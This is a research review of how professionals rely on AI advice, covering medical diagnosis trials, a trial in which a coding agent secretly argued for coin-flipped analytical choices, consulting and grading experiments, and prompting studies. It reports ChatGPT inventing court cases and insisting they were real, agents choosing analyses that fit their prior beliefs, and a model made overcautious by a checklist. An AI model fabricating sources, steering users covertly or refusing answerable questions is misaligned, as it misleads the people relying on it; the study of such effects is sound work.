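Because the disease was invented, the doctors also had no specific knowledge of it for the system to displace. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to a classification system may be reasonable for someone who knows nothing about the disease and assumes that others have validated the system. But every physician learns that a drug helps only if patients do better with it than without it, and few of these doctors seem to have applied that idea. In practice, doctors may not correct a bad AI system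 even after using it for a long time.

### Consultations instead of written cases

In a consultation, unlike in a vignette, the physician has to draw the facts out of the patient. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 simulated spoken consultations with 13 Spanish family doctors. GPT-4o played the patients, and the researchers chose difficult cases. In 140 randomly selected consultations, an assistant based on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini listened to the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. In the other 120, the doctors worked without the assistant or any reference material.

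The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. After adjustment, their answers included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, a gain of 12.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). They also put the right diagnosis first more often with the assistant, but this gain was smaller and could be due to chance. Consultations took about 11% longer with the assistant. A fairer comparison would have let the unassisted doctors look things up. At least one author is affiliated with the assistant's manufacturer, Medsys AI.

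To measure over-reliance, Cusacovich and colleagues also ran the assistant during the unassisted consultations but hid its suggestions. This let them estimate how often doctors would make the assistant's mistakes anyway. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it put the same wrong diagnosis first in 29 of 51 consultations (57%), compared with 19 of 47 (40%) for doctors who couldn't. Many of the 29 shared mistakes would therefore probably have happened without the assistant. The adjusted difference of 17 percentage points could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 36.8).

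In the same data, right and wrong suggestions seem to have influenced the doctors about equally. If the leading suggestion was right in all the remaining consultations, doctors agreed with it in 73 of 89 (82%) when they could see it and 47 of 73 (64%) when they couldn't. Seeing a right suggestion therefore raised agreement by about 18 points, compared with about 17 for a wrong one. On this rough calculation, the doctors benefited because the assistant was right more often than it was wrong, not because they chose well when to follow it.

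The assistant helped mostly in the harder half of the cases. Accuracy rose by 44 points in the hardest quarter and by 31 points in the next hardest, but fell by almost 8 points in the easiest. The drop might mean that the assistant led doctors away from diagnoses they would have made alone. However, Cusacovich and colleagues, who treat this analysis as exploratory, defined difficulty by how the unassisted doctors had done, with an average of only three unassisted consultations per case. A case on which those doctors happened to do well would count as easy, and the assistant would then look harmful even if it did no harm.

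Only one of these language-model trials involved real patients, and it found that the chatbot had no detectable influence on what doctors wrote. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied 111 specialists and 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China. Two-thirds of the patients talked to a chatbot before seeing the specialist. The chatbot took a medical history and wrote a report with preliminary diagnoses and suggested tests. Specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading the report. Their consultations took 3.1 minutes when patients had used the chatbot alone, compared with 4.4 minutes without it.

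Tao and colleagues then tested whether a statistical classifier could tell the notes of patients who had used the chatbot from the notes of those who hadn't. It did little better than chance. They also found no significant differences in the recorded history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. These results suggest that specialists didn't copy the chatbot's reports wholesale, but copying was difficult because the study had them read each report on the patient's phone to prevent them from pasting it into their notes.

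The analysis provides much weaker evidence about whether specialists accepted wrong suggestions. If most reports contained the diagnosis a specialist would have reached anyway, following them would not have changed the notes. Any over-reliance would show up in the minority of cases where the report was wrong, which the analysis did not examine separately. Many notes were also blank or sparse, so a small shift would have been hard to detect. Of the 111 specialists, 72 called the chatbot useful for their decisions, and most of those 72 gave its diagnostic suggestions as a reason. Either the suggestions influenced decisions in ways the notes didn't capture, or the specialists overstated how much they used them.

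### When physicians made too little of the model

An older trial became well known for a problem nearly opposite to over-reliance. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians an hour for up to six difficult vignettes. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their normal references. Their median score was 76%, compared with 74% for the other half, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%.

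GPT-4 could apparently outscore the physicians who had access to it by 16 points, yet that access barely improved their scores. Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them, but the trial didn't test any of these explanations. Dismissing correct suggestions is under-reliance, while writing a poor prompt is a different failure, because a physician can't rely on an answer that the model never gave her.

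Later trials found larger benefits. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* tested 92 physicians on decisions about treatment and further tests in five cases based on real patients. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0%, about the same as GPT-4 alone (43.7%), while those without it scored 35.7%. The physicians with GPT-4 also took about two minutes longer per case.

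The scoring in that trial may have hidden some over-reliance, because graders gave credit for good answers and did not penalise wrong ones. A physician could copy a long list from the model, including a bad idea, without losing points. Longer answers tended to score higher, and adjusting for length reduced the benefit of using GPT-4 from 6.5 points to 3.7. In a separate and more reassuring rating, graders judged that 7.7% of answers with GPT-4 and 7.5% of those without it could cause severe harm.

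*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial in Pakistan, reported a much bigger gain. All the physicians had taken a course on AI. Those using a language model averaged 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those using conventional resources. The model alone still scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians using it. As in Qazi and colleagues' trial, both groups had been trained, so the gain shows the effect of access to the model on trained physicians, not the effect of the training.

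According to Medical Economics, a magazine for doctors, a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies concluded that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform the AI alone. The magazine names algorithm aversion as one likely cause and reports that it is strongest among highly trained experts.

Under-reliance in one trial is compatible with over-reliance in another. A physician who can't tell a model's good answers from its bad ones will make both mistakes, and which one researchers find depends on how often the model is right. Almost every serious mistake will be a failure to follow the model if it is nearly always right, but following it will look like the main danger if half of its advice is wrong. How physicians receive the advice probably matters too. Goh and colleagues had physicians query GPT-4 themselves, while Qazi and colleagues gave theirs a finished recommendation, which is easier to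 accept.

### From planted errors to practice

The advice in most of these experiments was wrong far more often than a hospital would accept.

| Study | Adviser | How often the advice was wrong | Source of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues | GPT-4o | 3 of 6 cases | Planted |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Simulated AI | 12 of 40 mammograms | Planted |
| Vinas and colleagues | Simulated AI | Labels never informative | Planted |
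| Rosbach and colleagues | Image-recognition model | Substantial errors in about half of the images | The model's own |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | Assistant based on GPT-4o | 98 of 260 consultations, all on hard cases | The model's own |

Researchers plant errors because natural ones are too rare to study in a small trial. If a model is wrong in 5% of cases, 22 physicians with six vignettes each will meet only six or seven errors between them. Even with a newer model, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with ChatGPT-5.1, put errors into three of six cases. (Its main purpose was to test a warning display, which belongs with the later evidence on checks.)

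Trials with planted errors can still help estimate harm at a realistic error rate. In Qazi and colleagues' trial, flawed advice in half of the cases reduced the accuracy of the first diagnosis by 18.3 percentage points. If accuracy on the other cases was unaffected, it fell by about 37 points on the flawed ones. At an error rate of 5%, the average loss would be about 1.8 points, which a good model could easily offset by helping with the other 95% of cases.

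But error rates differ too much between studies to use a single one in this calculation. In the headache simulations described earlier, GPT-5.2 left the right diagnosis off its list in only 2.5% of cases when it had the full history. The assistant in the Spanish trial made a wrong leading suggestion in 38% of consultations, but it used older models, the cases were harder, and it had only the information the doctor had asked about. With the same loss per error, the average loss would be about 0.9 points at the first rate and 14 at the second. Models newer than any of these probably make fewer mistakes on typical vignettes, but they still depend on the information the physician gives them.

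The loss per error may also grow as models become more accurate, because physicians may check them less often. None of these trials measured how physicians' acceptance of suggestions changes as errors become rarer, which is probably the most important missing measurement for applying the results to current models.

Vignette studies also give physicians more time per case than many have in practice. Qazi and colleagues allowed 12.5 minutes per case. The specialists in Tao and colleagues' trial spent three or four minutes with each patient and saw about 28 patients per shift. If time pressure makes wrong advice more harmful, as it did in pathology, vignette studies may underestimate that harm in busy clinics.

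Other features of practice work in the opposite direction. A physician with a real patient can order a test, ask a colleague or see the patient again next week, and a pharmacist may stop a dangerous prescription. The physician is also responsible for the result, while a participant in an experiment risks nothing. These safeguards mostly catch mistakes after the physician has made them, so they could reduce harm to patients without reducing over-reliance.

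Researchers cannot ethically plant errors in advice about real patients, but hospitals could adapt the method Cusacovich and colleagues used in simulation. They would generate advice for every patient, show it in a randomly chosen half of the consultations, and have independent reviewers identify the wrong suggestions afterwards. The colonoscopy studies described earlier followed real patients, but they measured how doctors perform without the AI, not how often doctors accept its mistakes.

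Written cases also leave out the step where the methotrexate case went wrong. A vignette's author has already decided which facts matter and included them, so both the physician and the model start with the patient's medication list.

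## Evidence from data analysis, consulting, law and grading

Many expert decisions outside medicine, such as the choice of a statistical method, have no single right answer. A randomised trial that Anthropic published in October 2026 tested the assumption that experts still make the decisions that matter in such work when an agent writes the code and runs the numbers. The results do not support this assumption, which Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes as common.

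### An agent with a random preference

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 practitioners of causal inference (the branch of statistics that estimates what causes what) to advise a fictional farming cooperative. Each worked for about an hour with the coding agent Claude Code, which ran Claude Opus 4.8.

The cooperative, Greenfields, subsidised an advisory service for its farms. Participants had to estimate how much the service raised productivity, then recommend extending it to every farm or ending it. The board had set a threshold of a 3–4% gain, according to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. Because farms chose whether to enrol, the enrolled farms might have been better run from the start, and simply comparing them with the others could have misled the board.

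Participants had to make four analytical choices before making a recommendation. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's diagram of the options.

| Choice | One option | The other option | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per operating cost | Only the second counts extra spending against the service |
| Comparison method | Levels adjustment, which compares farms after allowing for measured differences | Difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed over time | Each method can go wrong in a different way |
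| Farms covered | All members | Enrolled farms only | The service may help the farms that signed up more than it would help the rest |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms count by production | Large farms dominate the second result |

These choices can reverse the recommendation. In an invented example, the service raises enrolled farms' yield per hectare by 6% but also leads them to spend 5% more. The gain in yield per hectare is well above the board's threshold, but yield per operating cost rises by only about 1%, which is well below it.

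For each participant, a separate coin flip decided which option the agent would favour on each of the four choices and on the final recommendation. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without misrepresenting the data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. Participants didn't know about the coin flips, and KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, reports that none guessed.

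On the four analytical choices, participants chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. By the measure described earlier for randomised leans, the agent shifted choices by 72 percentage points, since about 86% of people chose an option when the agent favoured it and 14% did when it favoured the other one.

Participants who had already taken a side switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed with them, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. The 60% is probably based on few cases. The agent stated its preference before the participant took a position in 77% of the 200 decisions, so participants went first in at most about 46, and the coin flips would have put the agent on the other side in roughly half of those.

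Research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. With 50 participants, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit of experience.

### From the analysis to the recommendation

The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller and uncertain. Participants were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend a policy if the agent leaned toward it (p = 0.069), a result consistent with either no effect or a substantial one. Herdagdelen and colleagues also tested whether the agent's lean led people to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate, such as extending a service they had found to be below the threshold. The estimated effect was 23 percentage points, but this too could be due to chance (p = 0.110).

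Participants did not necessarily keep control of the recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's leans on the four analytical choices were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations correctly, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Once an analyst has an estimate and the board has set a threshold, little is left to decide, so an agent that shapes the estimate can influence the recommendation with little direct argument. The 82% is less certain than the 86%, because four leans can combine in 16 ways and a pattern in 50 people may be partly due to chance.

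The researchers registered their analysis plan publicly, but only after the first 17 participants had started. Late registration gives weaker protection against researchers choosing an analysis because it gives the result they want. An effect of 72 points is far too large to be explained by such a choice. The late registration matters more for the smaller estimates, where a different way of counting might change whether a result is clear.

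A more important limitation is that the agent had instructions to take a side. An ordinary agent might offer a preference less forcefully, or describe both options, and so influence people less. The study also used only one task, with synthetic data. The participants knew the statistical methods but not farming, and nearly a third had worked in analysis for two years or less. An agricultural economist would probably have had firmer views about whether to measure yield by area or by cost.

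### Persuasion or displacement?

Neither option was wrong, so nobody in the trial accepted an error by following the agent. If participants over-relied on it, they did so by letting it make decisions that were theirs. It is harder to tell whether the agent led them to set aside what they knew or simply persuaded them.

Persuasion would be a fairly innocent explanation. An analyst who adopts difference-in-differences after hearing a good argument for it has done what a reasonable colleague would do, and she will naturally repeat that argument when she has to justify her choice. In the trial, 77% of participants repeated the agent's arguments in their justifications, sometimes almost word for word, but people who merely went along with the agent would do this too.

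However, the analysts' choices are hard to attribute to the arguments alone, because coin flips decided which case each analyst heard. Analysts mostly chose whichever measure they heard the case for, yield per hectare or yield per operating cost, and this mattered much more than which case was stronger. They had experience with the methods and probably knew the argument for the other measure, or could have worked it out, which would mean they had relevant knowledge and did not use it.

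Their behaviour during the task also supports this. In 39% of decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, and the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose differently. But KIberblick reports the researchers' view that many participants probably had no opinion yet when the agent gave its own. In those cases, the agent had no judgment to replace, but it may have kept participants from forming one. That counts as knowledge displacement only if the analyst would have used her own knowledge without the agent.

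Some participants may have been indifferent. If two options both look acceptable, deliberating seems a waste of time, and accepting a suggestion is quick. This would be sensible if the choice had no consequences. Here the choices did much to determine whether the farms would keep their advisory service, but a participant who considered them one at a time could easily have missed that.

Researchers could separate these explanations by asking participants afterwards to make the best case for the option they had rejected. Participants who can do so immediately already had the knowledge, and the rest were relying on the agent for expertise they lacked.

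Participants' accounts are a poor guide to how much the agent influenced them. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any of their answers, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Forgetting doesn't explain this, since they remembered most of their decisions accurately. But the 15% figure is weaker evidence of self-deception than it may seem, because participants were asked to justify their choices, and most people who give a reason don't say who gave it to them.

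The omission matters to anyone reading such a report, whatever its cause. A manager who reads a well-argued case for yield per operating cost will assume the analyst weighed the alternatives. Turner, writing for other data analysts, worries that an analysis can look sound while depending on judgment calls its author barely considered. Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, makes a similar point about scientific journals, which ask researchers to disclose that they used AI but not which choices it shaped.

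The trial also casts doubt on attempts to infer from a transcript who made the decisions. In Anthropic's study of about 400,000 coding sessions, a classifier credited people with about 70% of planning decisions, such as which approach to take. If an agent recommends a method and the analyst replies "yes, use that one", a classifier could reasonably credit the decision to the analyst. The 70% may therefore include many decisions in which the person accepted the agent's proposal.

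### When many analysts share one agent

Human analysts have biases too, so an analysis done without AI isn't neutral. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) describes earlier research in which scientists' findings aligned with their prior beliefs, because those beliefs influenced which of many defensible analyses they chose. But people's beliefs differ, and readers can learn from their disagreements how much a conclusion depends on the analyst.

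A widely used agent could remove that signal. When Herdagdelen and colleagues ran the agent without an assigned lean, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. If two analysts working separately were equally likely to pick either option for each of the four analytical choices, they would agree on all four about 6% of the time. If both instead followed the same agent's preference 86% of the time on each choice, they would agree on all four about a third of the time. A reader might take this agreement as confirmation, although both analyses reflect the same model. The calculation assumes that an agent's natural preferences influence analysts as much as assigned ones do, which the trial did not test.

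An agent's choice of analysis can also depend on its prior beliefs about the answer. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, agents assigned different beliefs explored different analyses of the same question and tended to select final analyses that fitted those beliefs, although nobody had told them to aim for a particular result. If a user's stated expectations influence agents in the same way, an analyst who mentions what she expects to find may get an analysis that supports it and mistake the result for independent evidence.

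Clear instructions reduce this tendency without removing it. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) compared how often the Chinese model GLM-5.2 reached a conclusion about an exposure and a disease when the framing matched its prior expectations and when it contradicted them. With neutral instructions, the gap was 88 percentage points. It fell to 72 when the prompt specified which causal effect to estimate, and to 54 when the prompt also identified the variables measured after the exposure, which an analysis of the total effect should normally leave out. An analyst can give such instructions only if she has already thought about these choices.

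These results don't show that the analysts in the farm trial would have done better work without AI. 凤凰网 reports serious flaws in method or code in 55% of analyses done without AI, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median analysis took 65 minutes with AI and 90 without. However, all 50 trial participants had an agent, and the trial randomised only what the agent favoured. The people without AI were a small separate group, so differences in skill or motivation could account for part of the gap.

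Even so, a gap that large would be hard to dismiss, and it is a problem for anyone who wants experts to keep their independence. An analyst who rejects the agent may keep her own view of the outcome measure but then make a coding error that ruins the estimate. She would do better to choose the outcome measure herself and let the agent write the code, but the trial suggests that people find it hard to separate the two tasks.

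### A model that predicts its own definition

The farm trial excluded outright mistakes by design. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave professionals a task in which an agent reliably makes a serious mistake. They watched 20 employees of a large technology company, five each from data science, design, product management and software engineering, work with GitHub Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Participants had 30 minutes and thought aloud as they worked.

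The task, taken from a real hiring assessment for data scientists, was to build a prototype that would predict which employees were likely to leave a company. The instructions stated that the dataset did not record whether anyone had left. Participants had to devise a proxy for leaving and then consider what a model trained on it could show.

If someone simply gives the agent the instructions, it tends to build a circular model. For example, it might define "likely to leave" as working short hours and attending few meetings, then use hours and meetings to predict who is likely to leave. Because the model just reproduces the definition, its accuracy can exceed 90%, and the finished notebook looks successful even though the model has learned nothing about who actually leaves.

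Of the 20 participants, 15 trained a model, and 11 of those handed in a circular one. None of the 11 noticed the problem. The only two participants who spotted or deliberately avoided it were experienced data scientists.

Ma and colleagues scored participants' expertise from a survey of their data-science skills rather than their job titles, and classed eight of the 20 as experts. Expertise offered little protection against the circular model. Among those who trained one, four of six experts and seven of nine novices fell into the trap, and the two rates would have been equal if one fewer novice had done so.

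The experts understood more of what they had made, scoring an average of 51% on questions about their own work, compared with 22% for novices. But only two of the eight experts had a fully working analysis with example results, compared with six of the 12 novices. Experts more often explored the data first, divided the task into steps and questioned the agent's output. Novices were more likely to paste in the instructions and skim the result. One designer sent only two prompts, the second asking whether the prototype met all the requirements. His notebook was complete, but he could answer none of the questions about it.

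Three experts also scored zero for understanding. One of them handed the work to several agents at once, chose not to look at their intermediate steps and ran out of time before he could review the result. His expertise did not help him because he had left its use until that final review. Other experts in the same small study protected their judgment, so how experts worked with the agent seems to have mattered as much as what they knew.

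Ma and colleagues had no group doing the main task without AI, so their study can't establish whether the circular models were knowledge displacement, even for the four experts. We don't know how many of these experts would have avoided the error alone, but there is reason to doubt that all of them would have. When participants later reviewed a flawed analysis without any AI, none of them noticed that its text described a negative relationship where the numbers showed practically none. People often fail to check a claim against the evidence, whether or not an agent is involved.

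The task also complicates the idea that a fuller prompt would have solved the problem. The instructions included the fact about the missing data, so participants who pasted them in passed it on. But the agent lacked a rule that an experienced data scientist may find too obvious to state, that the variables used to define an outcome must not also be used to predict it. These participants left out a standard for judging the answer, rather than a fact about the case, as the physician did with methotrexate.

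Participants who had expressed more trust in AI beforehand were more confident in their output (a rank correlation of 0.68), but the two researchers who graded the notebooks did not find these participants' notebooks more complete or more valid. Two participants asked the agent to criticise its own work, and both still ended up with circular models.

These percentages are rough because they come from 20 people at one company, and Ma and colleagues present them as hypotheses for larger studies. The time limit probably exaggerated the conflict between finishing and understanding. The original assessment allowed several days, which would have given a careful expert time to do both.

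### The consulting experiment of 2023

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues ran a much larger experiment that included the comparison group Ma and colleagues lacked. They randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short training overview on writing prompts.

Some of the consultants worked on 18 product development tasks, such as generating ideas and writing marketing copy. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked about 25% faster and produced results that graders rated more than 40% higher. The rest had to decide which of a company's brands had the best prospects for growth, in a business case that the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything the consultants needed, but the notes from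 interviews with company insiders changed what the figures meant.

About 84% of consultants without AI recommended the right brand, compared with 70% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also received the prompting overview. Because access to the model was randomly assigned, roughly one in five of the consultants who had it seems to have missed an answer they would have found unaided. This is clearer evidence of knowledge displacement than the farm trial provides. The overview did not protect people on this task, and may have encouraged them to trust the model more.

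Graders preferred the written recommendations of consultants who used AI, even among consultants who had chosen the wrong brand. So a client would have had trouble spotting the mistake from the quality of the writing.

These results are out of date, because GPT-4 is several generations old and a current model might well solve the case. The paper's idea of a jagged frontier, in which a model does well on one task and badly on another that looks equally hard, has held up better than its percentages. Models can do much more than they could in 2023, but a consultant still can't tell exactly which tasks they will do well.

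### Invented citations in court

The most public examples of over-reliance come from lawyers, because judges put them on record. The best known is *Mata v. Avianca*, in a federal court in New York. Roberto Mata said a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight, and the airline asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that he had sued too late.

Mata's lawyer Steven Schwartz, who had practised for about 30 years, needed precedents showing that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit. He asked ChatGPT for the argument and then for cases to support it. It produced several nonexistent cases with names, courts and docket numbers. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief without checking the cases and filed it on 1 March 2023.

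Two weeks later, the airline's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find the cases. In April the judge ordered LoDuca to provide copies, and he and Schwartz submitted what looked like excerpts from the decisions but had also come from ChatGPT. When Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, it replied that it was and that the others were in standard legal databases. In June the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to the judges whose names appeared on the invented opinions.

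Schwartz testified that he had searched for one of the decisions and failed to find it. He assumed that it was unpublished or hard to get, because it hadn't occurred to him that ChatGPT could make up a case. This matches the strong form of automation bias, because he followed the machine despite contrary evidence. Litigators know how to look up a precedent and what an empty search usually means. But Schwartz also took ChatGPT for a kind of search engine, so the failure came partly from not knowing how the tool worked, and not only from failing to use what he knew.

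Many lawyers have made the same mistake in later years, with much less excuse. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, maintains a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It had more than 700 entries by the end of 2025.

We can't use that number to work out how often lawyers over-rely on language models, because nobody knows how many filings they have prepared with AI. 700 bad filings would be 0.07% of a million but 7% of 10,000. The total can also rise because more people use AI, because judges and opponents check citations more often, or because lawyers become more careless. Many of the entries involve people who represented themselves and had no legal expertise for AI to displace.

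The database also captures an unusually easy kind of error to prove. Anyone with access to a legal database can establish in minutes that a case doesn't exist. A real case that a model has subtly misread is much harder to catch, and a weak line of argument that a lawyer adopted because a model suggested it first will probably never appear in a court's findings. (The professional duties that require lawyers to verify their filings belong with the later discussion of rules.)

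### Graders and the AI label

In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) used a grading experiment to test whether the same wrong advice has a different effect when people think it came from a machine. This question is narrower than whether experts generally defer to AI, as the evidence from analysts, consultants and lawyers alone might suggest. The researchers gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately inaccurate score, which the experts could revise. They told some experts that a person had given the score and others that an AI system had. Independently of the label, they also varied whether the score was too harsh or too lenient.

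Because the work and the scores were the same, any difference between the groups came from the label. Goulas and colleagues measured it with a "grading fairness gap", calculated from the expert's revised mark. Parker (2026) reports in *Humans Monitoring AI*, a news article about the experiment, that this gap was 22% larger under the AI label.

Parker takes this to mean that experts corrected the AI more readily than they corrected a person, especially when the AI had been harsh. The paper's title suggests the opposite, that experts let the AI's errors stand. A larger gap means more correction if it is measured from the score on the page to the revised mark, but more surviving error if it is measured from the mark the work deserved. Surviving error fits the title and the word "fairness" better, so Parker's account of the direction is doubtful.

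The experts responded differently to identical advice depending on whether it was labeled as coming from a machine or a person, so experts don't always judge advice on its merits or defer to a machine as they would to a colleague. The label made little difference to physicians in the medical experiment described earlier, so its effect seems to vary with the profession or the task. A school or hospital therefore can't assume that its own reviewers will behave like those in another study.

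The grading experiment also can't support a rule about how much experts should defer. Every score in it was wrong, so more correction was always better. If a grading system were usually right, changing its scores as readily could do more harm than good.

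## What adequate prompting is meant to do, and how well it works

Several of the mistakes described so far began with a poor prompt. The physician left out methotrexate, and the lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca* asked ChatGPT for cases to support an argument without asking whether the argument was sound. Adequate prompting might have prevented both mistakes. In Goh and colleagues' trial, physicians using GPT-4 scored far below GPT-4 alone. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) cites a lack of prompting skill as one proposed explanation.

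If that explanation is right, a good prompt should bring the expert's knowledge into the conversation and keep the expert using it after the model answers. Many studies have tested whether prompts improve a model's answers, which requires only a model and an answer key. Very few have tested whether prompts keep experts thinking, since that requires expert participants.

### One task, two prompts

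Suppose a hospital analyst has to choose patients for a programme that gives extra nursing support to people with complex illnesses. She decides to rank patients by how much their care will cost. She uploads last year's records and asks a language model for code that "predicts each patient's healthcare costs". She knows that some of these patients were already in the programme, which probably lowered their costs, but her prompt doesn't mention this.

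Suppose heart patients cost $20,000 a year without the programme and $12,000 with it, and half of them were enrolled. A predictor trained on all the records will estimate about $16,000 for a heart patient. If kidney patients cost $17,000 and none were enrolled, the predictor will rank them above heart patients, even though heart patients would cost more without the programme.

The analyst wants E[Y(0) | X], the expected cost Y for patients with characteristics X if they stay out of the programme. Her code estimates E[Y | X], the expected cost for such patients last year, whether or not they joined. The simplest fix is to train the predictor only on patients who stayed out. This works if some patients of every kind stayed out and if, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, joining was unrelated to what their care would have cost outside the programme.

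A better prompt might contain these lines.

| Technique | What she types | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying constraints | "We will use this to choose patients for extra nursing. I need each patient's expected cost if they don't join." | The code predicts something convenient that doesn't fit the decision |
| Supplying context | "Some patients in this file were already in the programme, and it may have lowered their costs." | A decisive fact stays in her head |
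| Having the model ask first | "Before writing code, ask me up to five questions whose answers could change the method." | She omits facts that seem too obvious to mention |
| Asking for rivals | "Give me three defensible methods and the best case against each. Don't recommend one yet." | The first workable method ends her search |
| Asking what would change the answer | "What would you have to learn about the data to abandon each method?" | Hidden assumptions leave her with nothing specific to check |
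| Requesting criticism | Later, with her own plan attached: "List the most serious faults in this plan." | The model's plan replaces hers |

She can only send the last line if she has written a plan, and no wording in the prompt will write it for her.

### Supplying facts works better than asking for care

In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write prediction code for a healthcare programme, a child-welfare hotline and a job-training scheme. In each setting, earlier decisions had affected the recorded outcomes. They varied how much the prompt explained and collected 9,240 responses. The table gives the share of responses whose code used an accepted method for predicting what would happen without the intervention.

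| What the prompt contained | Models tested in August 2026 | Newer models tested in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The task and data only | Healthcare 0%, child welfare 0%, jobs 20% | Healthcare 2%, child welfare 23%, jobs 78% |
| Also a plain description of how the intervention affects outcomes and how staff will use the predictions | 51–57% | 99–100% |
| Also the exact target, the assumption behind it and the method | 99–100% | 100% |

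This is strong evidence for supplying context. The newer models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, needed only a description in ordinary language. The consequences of leaving out the context vary, though. In the healthcare data, only about 0.9% of patients had joined the programme, so the wrong method would probably have changed few predictions.

Without the description, the newer models often mentioned the problem but wrote code that ignored it, in 57% of their child-welfare responses and 40% of their healthcare responses. Most of those child-welfare responses included a warning that the code did not predict what would happen without intervention, but fewer than half of the healthcare ones did. An analyst who runs the code without reading the explanation would miss the warning.

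A very directive prompt has a different weakness. When Zhang and Coston told the models to train on people who had not received the intervention, nearly all the code was correct. But only 2% of the older models' correct responses, and 21% of the newer models', mentioned an assumption that the method depends on. The analyst would get the code she asked for but little help in judging whether it suited her data.

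The analyst also has to know which facts matter. Zhang and Coston cite a widely used healthcare algorithm that treated cost as a stand-in for illness. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, because spending reflected the two groups' needs differently. Code with that fault could still pass the test in this study, and her better prompt doesn't mention the problem either.

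General instructions to be careful help models less than relevant facts do. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (2026) tested eight models on whether someone could take more of an over-the-counter medicine. Giving the models facts about the drug raised accuracy for all eight. A checklist made all eight better at recognising ambiguous questions, but four became less accurate overall. With the checklist, GPT-5.4-mini became cautious about nearly everything, so it recognised 95% of the ambiguous questions but scored only 30.9%, slightly worse than answering yes every time.

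Other clinical tests also had mixed results. *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance* (2025) tested three models that are now old on five stages of clinical decision-making and found that prompt engineering did not always improve their performance. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) reports that the safety benefit of one added set of instructions depended on who judged the answers.

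### Questions, rivals and criticism

Having the model ask questions can bring out facts the user wouldn't have volunteered, and it made diagnoses more accurate in Breda and colleagues' symptom-checker trial. But it may also affect how carefully people read the answer. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 members of the public each made three everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock, with an AI assistant. Each participant received one sound recommendation and two that broke a stated requirement. For example, a participant who needed a lock within a week might get a plan that took two weeks.

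Half of the participants first answered two questions about their preferences. They then spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each recommendation, while the others spent 81. They accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39% for the others. They also accepted more of the sound ones (76% against 61%), so the questions seem to have made people more likely to accept recommendations of either kind, without helping them tell good ones from bad.

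Some of that extra acceptance was reasonable, because the assistant tailored its recommendations to people's answers, while participants who got no questions received randomly chosen options and had more reason to ask for changes. Comparing results within the questioned group avoids most of this problem. Those participants accepted 60% of recommendations whose fault concerned a topic the assistant had asked about, and 43% of those whose fault concerned another topic. People may assume that an assistant has dealt properly with anything it asked about.

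More accurate answers can still make up for less careful checking. If an assistant is wrong 10% of the time, people who accept 39% of its errors will accept a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases, and people who accept 52% will do so in 5.2%. The questions would therefore have to prevent at least a quarter of the errors to offset the difference. They might well do so when an expert has left out something important, but these participants were not experts and the researchers fixed the number of errors in advance.

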